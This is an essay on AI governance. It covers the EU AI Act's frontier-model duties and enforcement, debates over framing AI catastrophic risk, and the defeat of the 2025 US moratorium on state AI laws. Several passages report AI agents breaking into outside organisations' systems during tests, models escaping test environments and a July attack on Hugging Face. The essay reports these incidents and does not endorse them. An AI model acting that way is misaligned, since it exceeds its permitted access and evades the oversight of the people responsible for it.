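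National security could not have served as the AI Act's legal basis, because the EU treaties leave it to the member states. The Act also exempts systems that companies supply exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If EU officials presented frontier AI mainly as a national security threat, they would be giving a reason for national governments, rather than the EU, to deal with it. The EU can still act against the danger that a commercial model helps someone build a weapon, but only by regulating the model as a product on its market.

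Article 114 has limits too, which the EU's Court of Justice set out in the Tobacco Advertising judgment of 2000. The EU had used the same power, under an earlier article number, to ban nearly all tobacco advertising, and Germany successfully challenged the ban. The court held that the EU has no general power to regulate the market, and that a harmonising law must actually remove obstacles to trade or appreciable distortions of competition. A ban on advertisements in magazines might do so, because magazines cross borders, but a ban on advertisements on hotel ashtrays did not help trade. The court accepted that public health could be a major consideration in a law that met this condition.

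Besides showing that AI is dangerous, the drafters needed to show that diverging national rules would split the market. The duties on frontier models would probably pass this test, because developers sell the same models throughout the EU and a different safety law in each country would make that harder.

A few provisions rest on Article 16 of the same treaty, which gives the EU power to protect personal data. They restrict how police use AI for purposes such as facial recognition in public places, and such limits are hard to justify as help for trade. The duties for frontier models do not rest on Article 16.

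### From intended purpose to market surveillance

Kaminski (2026), explaining the Act to American lawyers, describes it as structured on Europe's product safety regime. A tool that ranks job applicants would go through that regime as follows:

1. Intended purpose. The company states what the tool is for, in this case ranking applicants.
2. Risk class. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which carry the heaviest duties. The Act bans some other practices, such as social scoring, and requires little more than disclosure from an ordinary chatbot, as National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* explains.
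3. Standards. The Act states general requirements, such as risk management and human oversight, and European standards bodies turn them into technical detail. Authorities presume that a company complies if it follows an official standard.
4. Conformity assessment. The company shows that the tool meets the requirements before selling it. For a hiring tool the company does this check itself, while some products, including many medical devices, need an independent body.
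5. Market surveillance. National authorities watch what is on sale and can order a company to correct or withdraw it.

The manufacturer does much of the testing, as with American car seats. The Act allows a product to carry some risk. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) points out that the company has to identify risks, control them and then judge whether the "residual risk" is acceptable.

The first of these steps fails for a frontier model, which has no particular intended purpose. The same model might rank applicants, write poetry and look for security flaws in a bank's software. Instructions that state a purpose will not deter someone who wants to use the model to make a pathogen.

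The responsibility would also fall on the wrong company. A small firm that builds a hiring tool on a frontier model can check whether the tool ranks applicants fairly, but it did not train the model and probably cannot tell whether the model can provide instructions for making a nerve agent. That risk arises when the developer trains the model, before anyone has built a product for a specific purpose.

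The Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI only by the risk of its use. The member states and the European Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models during negotiations, according to *AI Act* (2025), a guide by the Parliament's research service. The final law regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. Kaminski regards the provisions on general-purpose models as a departure from the product safety framework. They keep its legal basis and its focus on placing a product on the market, but drop the assessment of what the product is for.

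### Articles 51 to 55

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7* (2024) quotes the three-part definition. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model. The reference to the market reflects Article 114, but the list of harms is broad enough to cover most worries about frontier AI.

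It would be hard to run a regulator on that definition alone, so Article 51 adds a number. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters (the model's weights) times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters that learned from 17 trillion tokens would just cross the line:

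6 × 10¹¹ × (1.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁵

The threshold is a tenth of the one in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that three models exceeded the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen more fell between the two thresholds.

Computation is only a rough guide to danger, since a better training method can produce a more capable model with fewer operations. The Act therefore allows exceptions to its computation threshold. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission, but may argue that the model does not present systemic risks. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risks. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* lists the factors it considers, which include the model's number of users, autonomy and access to tools. Under the European Commission's *Article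 51*, the Commission can also change the threshold by a delegated act, without a new law.

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 54 makes providers outside the EU appoint a representative inside it. Article 55 then adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

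- Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.
- Assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level.
- Keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.
- Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack.

These duties are binding but vague. Article 55 does not specify which tests a developer must run or how much risk is acceptable.

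### What the Code of Practice adds

Technical standards would supply the missing detail for ordinary products, but none yet existed for frontier models, so the Commission had independent experts write a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but Article 55 lets a company rely on the code to show compliance. A company that follows neither a code nor an official standard has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", according to Eduverse's copy of the legal text, *General-purpose AI models*. The code has more force than a White House accord because a company that refuses to sign it still has to satisfy the law.

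Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta signed none of it.

Under the safety and security chapter, a company commits to writing a framework that sorts risks into levels and specifies which levels are acceptable. It also commits to going ahead with a model only if the risks are acceptable by its own criteria. The company must specify who within it is responsible for those risks, because otherwise it could publish a framework that nobody in particular has to carry out. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this commitment and identifies four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and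 monitoring, and assurance.

The chapter also requires every signatory to assess the risk of loss of control, alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Loss of control here means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Act's definition of systemic risk does not name this risk, and a company could have argued that it was too speculative to be "reasonably foreseeable", but a signatory would find that hard to argue now.

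EU deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. CSIS lists two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The EU rules cover more kinds of incident than California's frontier law but can allow more time than the 24 hours California sets for the most urgent cases.

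The most contested part of the code was outside evaluation, which it requires unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company cannot find suitable experts. Industry groups complained that this went beyond the Act, while Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who led part of the drafting, said that companies should not "grade their own homework". The Act allows developers to evaluate their models internally, so the code does go further, but a company that chooses its own tests and judges its own results has a conflict of interest.

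Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that the AI Act itself obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). CSIS reads that duty as coming from the code rather than from the Act, so a developer that had not signed the code might have grounds to resist the testing.

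### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on model developers began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model and require a developer to reduce its risks, restrict its sale in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. California's frontier law caps fines at $1 million per violation, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*

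The AI Office has far fewer people than the companies it supervises. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 staff as enforcement began, and by October it had around 125.

The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information under the AI Act in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In one, the Commission asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the requests were titled "Simple request for information", but developers of models with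 systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties.

By then the Commission had to deal with AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. On 6 November it asked the two companies how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe, among other questions. Virkkunen said the companies had been filing reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing. This limits what a reporting duty can achieve, because developers cannot report incidents they have missed.

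According to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, OpenAI had also failed to report a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The failure to report it would be an obvious candidate for a first penalty if the Act covered the test.

### Models that are still in testing

Because the AI Act is product law, how far it applies to models before they are placed on the market is a major open question in EU enforcement. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before that point. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, have warned that the rules therefore do not cover the testing phase.

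The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risk run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affected the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

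The Commission has the better argument when a company goes on to sell the model. A developer cannot sensibly wait until after launch to assess a product's risks, and safety law applies to car makers even though they design the brakes before the car goes on sale. The Commission's position is weaker when a company keeps the model for its own use. Regnier's reference to the internal market explains why the EU may legislate, but a court would still have to find the duty in the text of the Act. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus.

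The power to take products off the market also has practical limits. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, considers it one of the Act's strongest tools but notes that a developer could say it had shut down the offending model and switched to another. The Commission would then have to start again with the new one.

The EU can also struggle to get access to a model. The New Indian Express reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of American export control orders. A US national security measure therefore delayed a European safety check.

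By late November the Commission had publicly used only its power to ask questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell call on the Commission to move on to evaluations, market removal and fines where necessary. They also want the EU to verify what developers say about their models, because the most demanding duties depend on the developers' own declarations. Any large fine would create political problems. When the EU fined Google €890 million in July under a competition law for digital markets, Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies.

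### What the Omnibus delayed

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys to 2 August 2028. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), legislators justified the delay by saying that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up authorities.

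The Omnibus kept the duties on frontier models, the Commission's power to fine their developers, and the 10²⁵ threshold. Developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as the original Act provided.

The EU has delayed the part of the Act that follows the product safety model most closely, while the frontier duties, which fit that model badly, are in force. The stated reasons for the delay help explain this. The frontier duties do not need dozens of technical standards or 27 national authorities, because the Code of Practice was ready and a single office enforces them. Child protection also moved faster. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Omnibus banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images from 2 December 2026, with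 fines of up to 7 percent of turnover.

### Fundamental rights and frontier duties

In the best-known scholarly criticism of the Act's design, *The EU AI Act*, Almada and Petit (2025) argue that the Act combines the legal traditions of product safety and fundamental rights protection, and that the combination can fail if the structural differences between them are ignored. In an earlier abstract, they called the Act a "legal medley" that risked delivering too little of either.

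IACL-AIDC Blog's *The EU AI Act* notes that European toy rules limit physical and chemical properties, which a laboratory can measure. Nobody can measure in the same way how much discrimination a hiring tool may cause. Product regulators also accept some residual risk in return for a useful product, but a person rejected by a biased tool may object that her right to equal treatment cannot be traded for the tool's usefulness.

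This criticism applies less to the frontier duties. Preventing a model from helping with a bioweapon is much closer to preventing a toy from poisoning a child than to protecting free expression. But the problem of measurement remains because, unlike lead in paint, loss of control has no agreed limit, and the Code of Practice lets each company choose its own limit.

Supporters of the product safety basis can reply that it produced binding duties, while American law has mostly required disclosure. CSIS concludes that the EU rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any current US state law. The EU rules and the state laws compare as follows on the five-grade scale.

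| Grade | AI Act | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Published safety plans | Documentation for regulators, with no express duty to publish a safety plan | A written safety framework, which companies may publish in summary |
| 2. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection | Binding duty to report; EU whistleblower law also applies | Deadlines of 2 to 15 days |
| 3. Independent audit | Not required, though the Commission can evaluate a model | Outside evaluation, with two exceptions |
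| 4. Required testing before release | Developers must evaluate their models but largely choose the tests | More detail on methods; the company decides which risks are acceptable |
| 5. Power to block or halt release | The Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | Nothing further |

The Act therefore reaches the highest grade but leaves the third, outside audits, mostly to a voluntary code. Illinois goes further on audits, which its 2026 frontier law makes compulsory. The EU can intervene to halt a model, but developers do not need anyone's approval before releasing one, so the Act does less than the Humans First letter asked of Trump.

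It is less clear that product safety framing persuaded anyone to adopt the Act's obligations for frontier developers. According to CSIS, national governments were reluctant from the start to impose such obligations, and the EU rushed to change its draft after ChatGPT appeared. CSIS also finds that EU negotiators used President Biden's 2023 executive order, which had its own computing threshold, as a benchmark. Biden had based the order's reporting rules for AI developers on the Defense Production Act, a national security statute.

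## The case for arguing from catastrophic risk directly or through experts

The experts who drafted the EU's Code of Practice made signatories assess loss of control without first convincing the public that it could happen. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to ban superintelligent AI (systems that outperform people at most mental tasks), thinks advocates must convince the public first. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez, who leads the group's work with British parliamentarians, calls this a deliberate bet that a problem must become common knowledge before anyone can deal with it.

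Arguing directly from catastrophic risk ties the remedy more closely to the danger than the other frames do. A chatbot filter may satisfy a legislator who wants to protect children, but not one who fears that developers will lose control of their models. The direct argument is also harder to accept, because listeners have to believe that a commercial product could kill enormous numbers of people.

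The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, has come to a similar view. Its best-known figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, treated public persuasion as a distraction for decades, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. In 2025 they published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and in February 2026 they met Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices.

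### ControlAI's count of legislators

ControlAI asks parliamentarians to sign a short statement calling on the UK to introduce binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. The statement cites Nobel laureates, scientists and AI executives as saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Some MPs and staffers who saw a draft predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

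Between September 2024 and February 2026, García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them to parliamentarians in person, and more than 100 parliamentarians signed. She says the first ten were the hardest to win. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing their colleagues.

An outside assessment, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, counted 125 supporters by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 46 were MPs, or 7 percent of the Commons. The rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

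The staffers were clearly wrong, but it is hard to say how much the word "extinction" helped, because ControlAI did not test a statement without it. The statement also warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) likewise describes the British signatories as a coalition that recognises superintelligence as a national security threat. The Canadian version says that protecting Canadians from superintelligence "must be a national security priority", according to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*. García Martínez also attributes some of the interest to present harms, since sexualised deepfakes led some parliamentarians to ask whether existing law was adequate.

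Signing also requires little commitment, because signatories are asking for regulation that the government had already promised. ControlAI now wants a prohibition, and a growing number of parliamentarians have publicly called for one, which is better evidence of persuasion than a signature.

Andrea reports that the group had briefed more than 90 US congressional offices by March 2026. A separate appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, called for a prohibition on superintelligence and drew almost 65,000 signatures, according to the Future of Life Institute. The signatories included Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. People with opposed politics can evidently endorse the same direct warning, though neither Bannon nor Rice had to vote on a bill.

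Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, doubt that such warnings can mobilise the wider public. They argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot see how extinction relates to their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 respondents, they favour talking about jobs, relationships and mental health. García Martínez's experience is compatible with this, because an MP can ask questions in a half-hour meeting, unlike a voter who sees an advertisement.

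### Leicht's argument against a mass movement

Anton Leicht agrees with ControlAI that advocates should not rely on other people's grievances, but he does not want them to build a popular movement at all. Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025, argues roughly as follows:

1. Most people who support AI regulation do so for reasons other than catastrophic risk. A mass movement would therefore have to draw on fears about jobs, the environment, inequality and large technology firms.
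2. Useful safety policy keeps changing because the technology does. Movements hold on to specific demands, and their members often see a change of demand as betrayal.
3. Nobody can see the risk of extinction fall. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because they could point to the number of deaths, but AI safety has no such number.
4. Without a stable demand or a measure of success, the movement will drift towards simpler causes. Politicians can then satisfy it with rules that do little about catastrophe.
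5. Once opponents discover that safety donors helped to organise the movement, they will dismiss genuine public support as fake too.
6. The public and politicians will blame experts for the movement's worst moments, especially if the two share funders.

He concludes that advocates should protect their standing as experts and rely on narrow groups that speak for a real constituency. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. He suggests similar groups for workers or artists concerned about copyright. A narrow group has less scope to drift from its purpose, and if it embarrasses itself, it is less likely to damage the reputation of AI safety researchers.

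Later events support Leicht's fifth premise. Much as he predicted, David Sacks and others attacked Humans First over its origins. His fourth premise also looks plausible. Landes says in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that voters in the November 2026 ballot measures on data centres were mainly worried about utility bills, noise and strained infrastructure.

The second premise is too strong, because a law can allow for changes in technology. Leicht gives a training threshold of 10²⁵ operations as an example of an outdated demand, but the European Commission can adjust the EU's threshold. A movement could likewise demand that an agency set the threshold, leaving the number to specialists.

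His remedy also has a gap. Artists who want payment for their work have little reason to push for testing AI models for bioweapons risks, so narrow groups could get everything they ask for without securing a frontier safety provision. The experts would have to secure that provision themselves. In an earlier essay, Leicht wrote that politicians no longer regarded safety experts as neutral and that catastrophic risk ranked too low among voters' priorities to move them. If so, protecting the experts' credibility is sensible but may not be enough.

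### Side roads and shared words

Transformer's reply is that present concerns can lead people to care about catastrophic risk. Alex McCoy, who then ran the left wing of Humans First, told Transformer that concerns about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres are "symptoms" of unaccountable billionaires concentrating power, and that people worried about extinction oppose the same thing. He adds that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that whichever groups have organised will shape the result. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to the public, talks of taking "side roads to get to the destination".

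Existential risk also ranked last among the public's worries about AI in a 2025 poll, according to the article. Advocates who join a coalition therefore have little public enthusiasm to lose, but they could still lose the expert credibility that Leicht wants to protect.

There is little evidence that people drawn in by other AI issues go on to worry about catastrophic risk. Sherman himself came to the subject directly, through a 2023 magazine article in which Yudkowsky predicted that everyone would die. But direct arguments about catastrophic risk have not drawn large crowds either. A March 2026 protest in San Francisco against the race to build superintelligence attracted between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

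Direct warnings also carry the reputational risk that Leicht describes. The Center for AI Safety dropped Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him, because clips surfaced of him saying that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the language. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old over a Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman's house. The suspect had reportedly written about extinction risk and posted on the public forum of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack.

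Researchers disagree about how much such episodes harm moderates. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, told Transformer for its article *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that a radical wing can raise a whole cause's profile or damage its reputation. Insulate Britain's road blockades were unpopular, but her organisation credits them with putting home insulation on the agenda, an issue on which more moderate groups made progress. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates if the public can tell them apart, but doubts that it could if both had the same donors.

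People on AI safety forums now debate "conflationary alliances", whose members use the same word for different things. For example, a parent and a researcher might both campaign for "AI safety testing", but a law that only required testing whether chatbots flirt with minors would satisfy only the parent.

Supporters of broad coalitions reply that many different worries can increase support for a shared policy. Their critics answer that the policies most likely to prevent a catastrophe are drastic, such as an agreement with China to pause frontier development. They argue that politicians will accept such measures only if they understand what the pause is for, and that many still picture a better chatbot when they hear "superintelligence". On this view, a large coalition becomes useful only once an adequate policy exists and needs nothing more than votes to pass.

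The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because much depends on whether the allies have agreed on a policy or only on a slogan. PauseAI's American branch welcomes people with any worry about AI as long as they support its proposed solutions. Rogers likewise thinks the climate movement holds together because its many factions share the goal of slowing and reversing warming. A coalition behind the text of the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill would run little risk of confusion, even if half its members cared mainly about jobs, but it could still split if opponents offered some members a deal.

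### The Hoes and Gilardi experiments

Critics of direct framing have long complained that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests this claim in three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

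They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about either existential risk, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, and in the later studies also how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

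The existential headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms:

- Belief that AI could cause immediate harms rose by 0.18 points in the first study. The rise of 0.12 in the third was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses.
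- The expected impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale in the second study, just short of significance after correction. The third study found no such fall.

Participants in every group of the third study thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. The experiments are good evidence against the idea that existential risks simply distract individual readers from immediate harms. But they measured opinions right after one set of headlines, and survey respondents don't have to divide limited time between issues as a legislature does. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention remains an open question.

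Advocates choosing between child safety and direct framing need to know whether stories about present harms reduce concern about catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi had a group that could help answer this, but they discuss only the effects of the existential headlines. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes the broader view that concerns about AI tend to reinforce one another. That may well be true, but the published result supports it in only one direction, and only weakly. A proper test would show people stories about chatbots and children and then ask whether they still wanted frontier models tested for loss of control. It would also help to know whether legislators who had just passed a chatbot law became less willing to pass one on frontier models.

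### After the 2026 break-ins

In his earlier essay, Leicht noted that support for nuclear power fell sharply after the Three Mile Island accident, and warned that AI might not give a similar warning before a real catastrophe. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) asked whether the July attack on Hugging Face was that warning. It said that people had dismissed predictions of such incidents for years as hypothetical or alarmist.

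Advocates of direct framing could now point to events. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to MeriTalk, Sanders' office justified the bill by citing incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into outside systems or escaped controls. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and then require federal approval before deployment. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill.

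This goes beyond the highest of the five grades, because it would also stop companies from training the systems during the pause. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* says the House version covers models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations and has the department's secretary adjust the figure every year, which partly addresses Leicht's worry about outdated demands. By September, British legislators had a bill to ban superintelligence too. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links both countries' bills to growing fear of systems escaping human control, so ControlAI cannot easily claim that its briefings produced the British bill.

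Experts also used the incidents. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued that oversight has to cover models that companies use internally, not only tests before release (article summarised in CSET's *Helen Toner*, 2026). Leicht thinks experts can manage this kind of quick change in policy and movements cannot. The incidents also weaken his third premise a little, since people can count break-ins even though they can't observe the risk of extinction.

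But people can frame the same break-in differently. This one led state attorneys general to complain about a careless company, and an advocate who wants to talk about extinction still has to explain how a break-in could lead to it. Sanders combines the direct argument with populist and consumer arguments. In the sponsors' announcement, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reproduces, he called AI "an existential threat to humanity" and attacked "Big Tech CEOs" who write their own rules. In a Senate speech on 2 December, he added the consumer argument that regulators would act at once against unsafe toys or contaminated restaurant food, according to IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*.

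Neither version of the bill has left committee, and Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January 2027. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects a presidential veto would stop most strong bills on AI, because overriding one takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. He sees better prospects for whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reporting and perhaps a "kill switch" for dangerous systems.

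## What defeated the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws

In the summer of 2025, opponents of the moratorium on state AI laws needed only 51 senators to remove it from a budget bill that the Senate was still amending, compared with the 67 needed to override a veto. Parents, populists, governors and consumer groups all campaigned against the moratorium, and each can claim credit for its defeat.

### From a ban to a funding condition

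Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, first proposed a moratorium in 2024, according to Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, raised the idea at a hearing in May 2025. Sam Altman told him it was very difficult to imagine complying with 50 different sets of regulation (Brown and O'Brien, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, 2025).

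In mid-May, the House Energy and Commerce Committee, chaired by Kentucky Republican Brett Guthrie, approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws during a 26-hour session on Trump's budget bill (Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025)). The House passed the bill with the ban in it before most opponents had organised.

Senate Republicans were using reconciliation, which lets a budget bill pass with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes, but the Byrd Rule keeps out provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget. Cruz therefore turned the ban into a requirement that states pause their AI laws to receive certain federal money.

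Senator Ted Cruz first proposed that states regulating AI lose access to money from a $42 billion broadband fund, but by late June he had narrowed the condition to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure (Insurance Journal, 2025). Split equally, the new fund would give each state $10 million, which California could easily have turned down. But Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, argued that the wording still put the $42 billion at risk. The commerce secretary has to approve each state's broadband plan, and her office thought he could refuse any plan that left out the new money and its conditions.

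The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, accepted Cruz's provision on the weekend of 21 June. She then reconsidered the broadband question and ruled on 27 June that a narrower version of the provision could stay, States Newsroom reports.

By then 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had opposed the provision. Public Citizen's *Bipartisan Opposition to Cruz’s AI Moratorium Gains Momentum* also counts 260 state legislators from both parties among the opponents. The governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, praised Trump's budget bill and his vision of American AI dominance, and objected only to a provision that "takes away states' powers to protect our citizens", as Woolf reports.

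### The Cruz–Blackburn compromise

On Sunday 29 June Cruz announced a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, one of the moratorium's loudest Republican critics. It shortened the moratorium from ten years to five and named kinds of state law that could stay in force, including laws on deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. Blackburn wanted to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice. Nashville's music industry had championed the act.

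Cantwell's office published the amendment's key clause in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*. The clause exempted from the moratorium common law and any "generally applicable law or regulation", provided that these "may address without undue or disproportionate burden artificial intelligence models" and other automated systems. The law also had to do so "to reasonably effectuate the broader underlying purpose of the law or regulation".

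In *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, Arnold and Bullock (2025) concluded that the clause would probably fail to protect the laws Blackburn cared about. A comma separates the burden test from the list before it, which suggests that the test applies to everything on the list. The ELVIS Act almost exclusively targets AI, so AI companies would bear nearly all of its burden. Arnold and Bullock also expected that companies could sue to stop a state from enforcing its law.

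For a state that took the money, the clause would probably have worked as follows.

| State law | Does it apply beyond AI? | Does it burden AI disproportionately? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fraud statute | Yes | Probably not | Stays in force |
| Child safety law on social media algorithms | Arguable | Arguable | Years of litigation |
| ELVIS Act | Arguable | Probably | Probably suspended |
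| Maine's law on disclosing that a chatbot is not human | No | Probably | Suspended |
| Safety law for frontier models | No | Yes | Suspended |

Supporters disagreed. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, argued that the new wording made Blackburn's favoured laws more likely to survive, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. His argument was reasonable, because a court might hesitate to decide that Congress had listed child safety laws as an example and then exempted almost none of them. But the previous draft had exempted generally applicable laws without any burden test, and the AFL-CIO complained that under the compromise even an ordinary negligence claim against an AI company would have to pass one.

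On Monday a coalition of more than 130 organisations sent senators a letter asking them to reject the new text, arguing that laws written in response to AI "burden AI systems by design" (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*). A commentary published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, credits the letter with changing Blackburn's mind. Andrews writes in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that Blackburn abandoned the deal less than 24 hours after making it, when Cruz refused to delete the burden test.

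Blackburn said the provision could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". That night she and Cantwell introduced an amendment to strike section 40012, the moratorium. Cruz withdrew the compromise, and shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Later that day it passed the budget bill by 51 votes to 50.

### Counting to 51

The Senate had 53 Republicans and 47 Democrats, counting the independents who sit with them. A tied amendment fails, so if every Democrat voted to strike, opponents needed four Republicans. In the last week of June, The Texas Tribune (2025) named Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin among the most ardent Republican opponents:

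47 + 4 = 51

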